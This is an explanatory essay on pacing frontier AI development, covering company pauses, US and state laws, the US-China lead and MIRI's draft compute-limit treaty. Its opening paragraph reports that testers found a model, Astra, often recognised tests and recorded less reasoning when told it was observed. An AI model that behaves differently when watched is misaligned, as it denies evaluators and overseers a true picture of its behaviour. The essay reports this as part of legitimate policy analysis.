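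OpenAI's experience with its model Astra is less encouraging. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because the model was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time when it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

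The most discussed pause is Anthropic's. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better against theft and improve its alignment. He called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, put the delay into its model of AI progress and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

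*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces a model that forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. The model includes a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers improve AI, and the improved AI then helps them more. Delaying a pretraining run interrupts only part of this loop. Anthropic's researchers keep working with their existing models, and they can use whatever they discover in the delayed run when it starts. They can also keep improving existing models through post-training, the later stages in which a model learns from practice tasks and feedback. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

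So what Anthropic mainly loses is the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers if it had arrived on time. A crude version of the sum is

delay in danger ≈ length of the pause × fraction of research speed lost

A 42-day pause that made research 6 per cent slower would delay it by 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days. This calculation illustrates how a six-week pause can cause a much shorter delay, but the 6 per cent was chosen to fit the result and does not come from Lifland, whose model simulates the whole course of development. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

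A shorter restriction can have a larger effect if it applies to every new model, because each wait holds up research on the next one. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait before using new models for research the whole time AI was taking over that research, full automation would come about two weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from Lifland's group and finds that superintelligence would come 37 days later.

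The figure of 2 to 3 days is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic has given the world six extra weeks. It is a poorer measure of whether the pause was worthwhile, because Amodei wanted safety work to catch up. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related teams, and more than a hundred other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That could matter even if the dangerous model arrived no later than it would have without the pause. A leader that slows down may also slow its followers, because they learn from its models and sometimes steal its methods. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about Chinese and American companies.

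Outsiders cannot easily check the pause. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is finished. It still concludes that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Still, it gives other companies no reason to expect that a short delay would lower their share price.

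### Slowing down together

Developers that pause together would avoid much of the disadvantage of pausing alone, since none would fall behind the others. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when one developer's model shows dangerous capabilities in tests, that developer and the others should all pause. Scientists have done something similar. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the 1975 Asilomar conference with helping to keep research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of safety. It adds that commercial rivals rarely hold back, citing Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

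Competition law is another obstacle. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and slower improvement could count as less. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

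Both men could be right. A company needs no waiver to hire evaluators or delay its own model, and the subscribers would have to show that the four companies agreed to act on the idea they had all praised. But a binding promise by rivals to slow down together is much closer to what the law forbids, and is also the kind of company action most likely to work. Even a weak lawsuit may lead lawyers to advise against meetings where rivals could negotiate such a promise.

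### Speaking up from inside

Coxon had already decided to leave when he spoke out, but employees who stay have more to lose. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

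Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for OpenAI and others. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

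Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without knowing what information the three shared and what the rules allowed. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets from outsiders, even friendly ones. But an embedded evaluator learns a great deal from talking to staff, who will probably say less if they are unsure which conversations could get them fired. The dispute therefore matters for the Race to the Top whichever side is right.

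### The record of voluntary promises

The Accord had a precedent in the voluntary commitments on AI safety that Meta, Google, OpenAI and others gave the Biden White House in 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, as The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reports. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was only about 50 per cent, although OpenAI got 83 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, but a company's promise puts little pressure on its rivals if nobody can see that the company is keeping it.

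The Accord improves on this a little by giving each company an outside auditor. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and there is no penalty if the board ignores the report. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the event without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Companies have also weakened their own safety promises. Anthropic used to say it would stop developing more powerful models if adequate safeguards were not ready. It dropped that commitment because its rivals were pressing ahead, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework in 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without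 similar safeguards. Both changes let less careful companies set the standard, which is the reverse of the Race to the Top. Amodei still believes in that strategy, but he now says that only a law can get every company to comply.

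## The case for national rules

A law binds every company in a country, so none loses ground to its competitors by obeying it, and the companies don't need a private agreement that might break competition law. In June 2026 the American government showed that it can act fast. On 12 June it banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, then Anthropic's latest model, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Later that month the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, and Altman told staff that the government would approve customers one by one. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, concludes that the United States now has a licensing regime for frontier models. Both orders restricted who could use a finished model, but neither stopped a company from training the next one.

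The United States could do more alone than any other country, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and design nearly all the chips. A national regulator can demand documents, send inspectors and protect employees who report a breach, whereas an international inspector would first need each state's permission. Lifland and colleagues think the American government could order companies to slow down today with essentially no further preparation. Slowing American companies slows frontier development as long as the most capable models are American, so the case for national rules depends on how long the American lead would last.

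### Existing laws

Three laws use a compute threshold to decide which developers they cover. None of them limits how much computation a developer may use.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
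| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from parts of this. If training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce any systemic risks and protect the model from theft. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. The Act applies to American and Chinese developers if they want European customers, but the EU cannot restrict what a company trains elsewhere if it gives up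 those customers.

SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. But the company largely decides how much risk is acceptable, and the maximum fine is about the price of 33 H100s. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another "for real".

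The RAISE Act is similar to SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a new office inside the state's financial regulator. All three laws should help governments learn about dangers sooner. Only the EU law lets officials take a model off the market, and none would slow a company that files the required paperwork.

### Proposals for American law

Amodei wants federal legislation that would go further. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) summarises his five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Evaluators would work inside each company. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds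 before advancing further.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or about four months.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Zvi strongly agrees with both points but asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He cannot see how to specify a report that Meta or xAI could not easily game. A separate Anthropic proposal, described by The Decoder, would partly address this by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that no company could choose the most lenient one. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to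 outlaw superintelligence permanently.

The AI Futures Project offers four options for pacing AI development:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers
- quotas for compute, for example at least 70 per cent for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research
- a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine
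- a cap on risk, such as less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors judging each company.

Lifland and colleagues would start with the pause, then adopt either the quotas or the nine-month rule, and work towards the cap on risk. The quotas have a practical advantage, because an auditor can measure how a company uses its chips without deciding which research is dangerous. Companies would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions, which removes most of the incentive to break the rules by using that share for capabilities research. The cap on risk comes closest to what the group wants, but it needs estimates that nobody can yet make with any precision. The example figure is also loose, since a company that ran at 1 per cent a month would have an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year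 (1 − 0.99^12).

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is more cautious. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, so they look for measures that would be worth having even if AI never automated its own research. They want companies to publish more about how far they have automated AI research, and Congress to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Several bills already contain some of these measures. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents with models they use only internally.

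If pacing became necessary, the institute would first define a level of automation that is likely to be dangerous. Companies that crossed it would then face incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. This is sensible preparation, but it would not slow any company until the government had set the threshold. Fist and colleagues also worry that a public backlash against AI will produce badly reasoned laws, such as a broad ban on new datacentres.

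### The proposed ban on new datacentres

Such a ban is before Congress. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her office, lists nine cosponsors for the House bill of 24 June. The act is almost certainly the bill that gained an export clause after its backers consulted Yudkowsky.

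Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts, enough for about 20,000 H100s, that has the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. Existing datacentres could keep running. The bill does not define "upgrading", so companies and regulators would probably go to court over whether replacing old chips with new ones counts.

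The ban would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting workers from losing their jobs to AI and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. New datacentres could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and would have to create union jobs. Most of these conditions have little to do with losing control of AI. Even if Congress solved the safety problem, a dispute about wages could keep the ban in place.

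The export clause would forbid sales of computing hardware for AI datacentres to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws comparable to all of these, so the clause would at first block sales to almost every country, including close allies. Nvidia could then sell very few chips for new AI datacentres at home or abroad. A national law would therefore nearly stop the world's stock of American AI chips from growing, although China could still make its own.

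The bill has not passed either chamber. In March, Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance. Its prospects have improved since then, because Democrats won both chambers in November after a campaign in which datacentres were a major issue. On 17 November, several current and incoming members urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026). But the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more datacentres, could then veto it. An economist interviewed by Newsweek warned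 that many politicians who want datacentre companies to cover their own costs would not vote to halt construction.

### How far behind China is

Senator John Fetterman responded to the bill by calling a moratorium "China First". David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, made the same objection. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

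Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, this gap measures how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The time China will need to reach today's American level would have to be forecast, and it could be quite different.

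Other estimates vary with the test. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the best Chinese open-weight models (those anyone can download) four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. The Norwegian researcher Havard Tveit Ihle found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, Hindustan Times reported. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on published questions, even by accident. American companies also hold back their best models for months before release, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's figure. Seven months is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

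### Why a slower leader means a slower follower

The objection that China would overtake assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their speed after American ones slowed down. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an analysis that challenges this, using estimates from the Institute for Progress. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months of this through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one:

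13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months

This is close to the gap that Epoch measured.

Distillation saves so much because a follower can train on a frontier model's successful answers and skip most of the search for them. American firms now use more than half of their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. The share was a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. When DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

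Chinese companies also benefit from learning what works, and from buying datasets for less than the leaders paid. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind others. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had published little about how it worked. If American companies stopped making better models, their followers would soon run out of new answers and ideas to copy.

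At least one Chinese company sees this as a weakness. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could help ByteDance catch up with those companies but would make it hard to overtake them. The ban may also have been meant to avoid trouble with the White House.

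Of the estimate's assumptions, the conversion of compute into months matters most. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that ten times the compute is worth one to two years. A 16-fold advantage would then be worth 14 to 29 months, so the estimate of 13 is cautious. The evidence on distillation is weaker, because an experiment with a small model is a poor guide to how many months a frontier developer saves. Saif Khan's estimate that the gap would almost double without distillation is a weak check, because he co-wrote the institute's recommendations and may be using the same work. The analysis also assumes that Chinese engineers do not get much more out of each chip than American engineers do. ChinaTalk defends this assumption by arguing that companies with more compute can run more experiments, and that Chinese efficiency gains soon spread to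 the United States.

### What a slowdown would cost

If each doubling of compute adds the same number of months to a lead, and a 16-fold advantage (four doublings) gives a lead of 13 months, then each doubling adds 3.25 months. The table applies this figure to a law that cuts the compute American companies may use for research while China's stays the same. The last column assumes that distillation always recovers half of the lead, whatever its size, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer.

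| American research compute after the cut | American advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A tenth | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

Giving up half of the compute shortens the visible lead by less than two months. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that such restrictions would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. That conclusion is less certain for severe cuts. The AI Futures Project's example quotas leave only 5 per cent of compute for ordinary research, compared with about half at OpenAI in 2025. This tenfold cut leaves a lead of about a month. China could also read the safety research that companies would have to publish.

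A quota also causes only a one-time delay. In this simple model, a company that loses half of its research compute falls 3.25 months behind its old schedule and then advances as fast as before. To delay the company further, the government would have to keep tightening the quota.

Longer waits before public release would do less harm to the United States. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap between the two countries to stay the same or widen. But the delay would not slow research inside the American companies, which would already be using their most capable models to develop the next ones.

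### How much time one country can buy

Amodei treats the lead over China as the limit on how much democracies can slow down. The arithmetic is simple if China keeps going at full speed. If the United States slows to a fraction *s* of its present pace, then

months until China draws level = lead ÷ (1 − *s*)

If the United States has a seven-month lead, the government can use it up quickly or slowly, but the total delay to American progress is seven months either way. Competitors would catch up after seven months of a complete stop, or after 14 months at half speed.

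MIRI's estimate that an American pause would gain about six months fits this calculation. It is probably too pessimistic, because it is close to the backward-looking gap and so makes little allowance for how much Chinese companies benefit from following American ones. If the institute's figures are right, Chinese companies are 13 months behind in what they could do with their own compute. They could approach today's frontier sooner by copying existing American models, but passing it would be much harder. A pause might therefore gain about a year. It would gain less if Chinese companies stole the latest models, or used distilled ones to speed up their own research.

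The government could first try to lengthen the lead. Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though the company would profit from weaker competitors. But stopping distillation would weaken the argument about drafting. If American companies blocked it completely, the visible gap would grow towards 13 months, but Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China. These effects largely cancel out, so supporters of national rules should not count both benefits in full.

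A longer lead might not persuade anyone to slow down either. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that officials react to China's apparent strengths in other fields, many of which matter little to frontier AI, so they can answer calls to slow down with "get ahead first" however large the lead becomes.

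An extra six months to a year would help if people use it well. It might cover the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work, but not Yudkowsky's thirty years. MIRI concludes that the risk of catastrophe is unacceptable on every path except one, in which humanity builds the means to restrict AI everywhere and then probably uses them for a long halt. Lifland and colleagues also want domestic pacing to become international as early as possible, but they would start without waiting for a treaty.

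## A treaty to halt development by controlling chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is MIRI's draft of a treaty that would impose such a halt. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary that includes precedents from earlier arms treaties. The United States and China would stop work towards superintelligence, persuade or press other countries to join them, and maintain the halt until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

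Article I forbids anyone to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft relies on limits that apply much earlier. It presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

### The limits on training

The main limits apply to the computation that goes into training a model.

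| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval beforehand, monitoring throughout |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

To train in the middle band, a developer must show its code and data to the agreement's technical staff and estimate how many operations the run will take. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the datacentre must each approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list. The staff can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if its abilities or behaviour worry them. They can also exempt work they consider safe, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, even from the upper limit.

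By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that limit of 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. Algorithms will also probably improve before any agreement takes effect, so the same amount of computation would then produce a more capable model than it does today.

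People could keep using DeepSeek-R1 and other older models. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so a ban on using them would be very hard to enforce. The 10^23 limit is meant to stop developers from turning old models into much better ones.

### Why sixteen chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and house it in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips, and large datacentres could stay where they are. Small clusters might have to move into bigger buildings, and their owners would then use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

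The number 16 makes sense only together with the training limits. If each H100 manages 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them do 8 × 10^15, so:

10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about two weeks

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

Someone with an unmonitored cluster can therefore finish the largest unrestricted training run in two weeks, but would need four years to exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. The agreement counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a cheat could reach the upper limit in two years, which is still a long time to keep a training run secret.

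The chip limit gives less protection in the middle band. The same 16 chips can perform 10^23 FLOP in about five months, so the limit would not stop their owner from training a model of that size without approval. Ten owners who linked their clusters over the internet could reach 10^24 in the same time, if slow connections did not delay them. To prevent this, the draft counts chips as a single cluster if they are in one place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second or work together on one job. It also limits a cluster's total memory. Enforcement would still depend on someone noticing that the ten clusters were working together.

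Ten thousand H100s in a declared facility could violate the treaty in 2.3 days by passing 10^24 FLOP, so monthly inspections would be too infrequent. The draft calls for continuous monitoring and requires operators to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot confirm what the chips are doing.

The timetable for registering chips is based on the same calculation. Scher and colleagues expect countries to bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the smallest in the second year. If training uses 8-bit precision, as they assume, clusters of 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 16 would need 1.2 days, 12 days, 117 days and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Monitoring would begin shortly before a cluster of each size could finish a banned run. This timetable seems more realistic than the text of Article V, which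 allows 120 days for all clusters.

Other rules are meant to stop new chips from adding to hidden capacity. Monitors would follow each AI chip from the fab to a declared facility, and a fab they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to one another but normally not to non-members. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might otherwise join, build a fab and leave. This requirement would let the United States continue to block sales of ASML's best machines to China.

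### Who would run it

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would make the main decisions, and both countries would have to agree to each one. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, supervise training and propose changes to the limits. It would share everything it learned with both governments, which would also run their own checks. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, could take part without signing the treaty. It already accepts IAEA inspections this way, through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

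Because both countries have a veto, neither can weaken or tighten the agreement alone. The head of the technical body may lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If the two governments cannot agree, the limit stays where it is, and better algorithms gradually make it less restrictive. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site also needs the council's consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

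A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, force against anyone who tried to build superintelligence despite the treaty.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They sketch six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. They start to track chips and fund research on verification.
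2. They set up secure channels between officials, tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test the methods for checking them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, and governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

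MIRI thinks a crisis or near miss could speed up the early stages. The move from the fifth stage to the sixth is the vaguest. MIRI suggests waiting until the alignment field has years of proven success and a consensus that its methods work, but the United States and China would both have to agree that this point had come.

### The ban on research

Better algorithms would keep improving AI under these limits, so Article VIII restricts research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation it needs. It also restricts work on training across scattered clusters and on better AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. MIRI wants researchers to risk arrest if they move to a country outside the agreement and continue their work there.

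Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a halt would fail without such restrictions. They estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. A single idea can cut it by more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate. An approach other than deep learning might need very few chips.

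Governments could instead keep lowering the limits. But if the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls to a third each year, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach home computers one or two years after that. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's homes or leave the limit unenforced. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of three to sixty each year. At a factor of sixty, the limit would reach home computers in about a year.

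This argument is strong for anyone who wants a halt lasting decades, but weaker for a halt of a year or two, because the limits include some margin and the slower estimates of progress may be right.

The chip limit would not do much to enforce the research ban. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), about half of the new algorithms behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The agreement would let anyone own 16 without monitoring. Governments would have to watch people instead, and penalties for breaking the ban could include prison. Scher lists 28 possible monitoring methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, software that records what staff do on their work computers, sting operations and lie detectors.

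Scher guesses that such a ban would cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress also slowed to a tenth of its earlier rate, the limit would take 35 to 46 years to reach home computers instead of 3.5 to 4.5, which would be long enough for most purposes. But progress would probably slow by less than effort, because researchers working at the same time duplicate and delay one another's work, and a government's best scientists might be among those who carried on. On the other hand, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team without a big cluster would struggle to tell which of its ideas would work at scale.

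In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called checking compliance with the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Checking would be even harder if AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors would have fewer human researchers to interview.

#### Where to draw the line

The ban allows work on applications such as drug discovery, provided the work does not advance general capabilities. Researchers often cannot tell in advance whether it will. Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and an official might well have classed it as a harmless application. An official cautious enough to block it would also have blocked much useful work.

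Alignment research raises a similar problem. The halt is meant to give researchers time for this work, but Article VIII does not mention it, and a method that makes a model follow instructions better may also make the model more capable. Scher and colleagues hope the ban will do little damage outside AI but admit that it may have to be "somewhat broad" within the field. Officials could also extend the ban to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers.

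#### Freedom of inquiry

It is unclear whether an American ban on publishing and teaching research would survive a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government used the act to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled. A case in the 1990s about publishing encryption code also ended without a binding precedent.

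Scher's other precedents are milder. The scientists at Asilomar agreed to their own restrictions, and the American pause in 2014 on experiments that make viruses more dangerous stopped only government funding. Biological weapons are a better example of an outright international ban, but a government can forbid those without forbidding most of biology. By contrast, much of the research MIRI wants to ban is ordinary work at AI companies and universities.

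The checks would also restrict researchers who obey the ban. American and Chinese officials could interview each other's scientists, and the scientists' own governments could supervise. That supervision offers little protection in a country without independent courts, where a scientist the government already distrusts could have good reason to fear the interview.

### Two other treaty drafts

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed the same upper limit of 10^24 FLOP two years before MIRI's agreement, and would have regulated developers from 10^21 FLOP. Miotti's treaty was stricter than MIRI's in one way, because it also banned possessing and using models above the limit. GPT-4, which was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, would have become illegal.

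Its other requirements were mostly weaker. Countries would report their own large concentrations of chips and later negotiate the creation of an agency to check the reports. Miotti did not propose a research ban, but expected governments to meet every year and lower the limit as algorithms improved.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier version of MIRI's agreement. The numerical limits in the two are nearly identical, but the book's draft gives power to different people and restricts more research.

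| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Oversight begins at | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Largest unmonitored cluster | Not fixed | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Use of existing models above the limit | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Restricted research | None | Any improvement to frontier methods, and all AI outside machine learning | Significant steps towards superintelligence, and work that undermines verification |
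| Who decides | An agency still to be negotiated | A council of 15 countries, by majority | The United States and China, by consensus |

The council in the book's draft has the same five permanent members as the UN Security Council, plus ten elected members. A majority can order an inspection anywhere, so no government can veto an inspection of its own datacentres. The United States or China might refuse to join because other countries could outvote them on a matter of national security. The later version gives both countries a veto, which makes it easier for them to sign but harder to act against them afterwards.

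The book's draft lets a developer start training if the agency does not respond within thirty days, although the agency can extend that period. Under the later draft, the run stops if either inspector does not respond.

The November version has a narrower research ban than the book's draft, which would restrict even research that makes existing models cheaper to run. The draft would also track the whereabouts of some researchers, while the November version would track only where they work.

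### What it would cost and when it would fail

Scher and colleagues list the costs of their own plan:

- the world would go without the benefits of more capable AI
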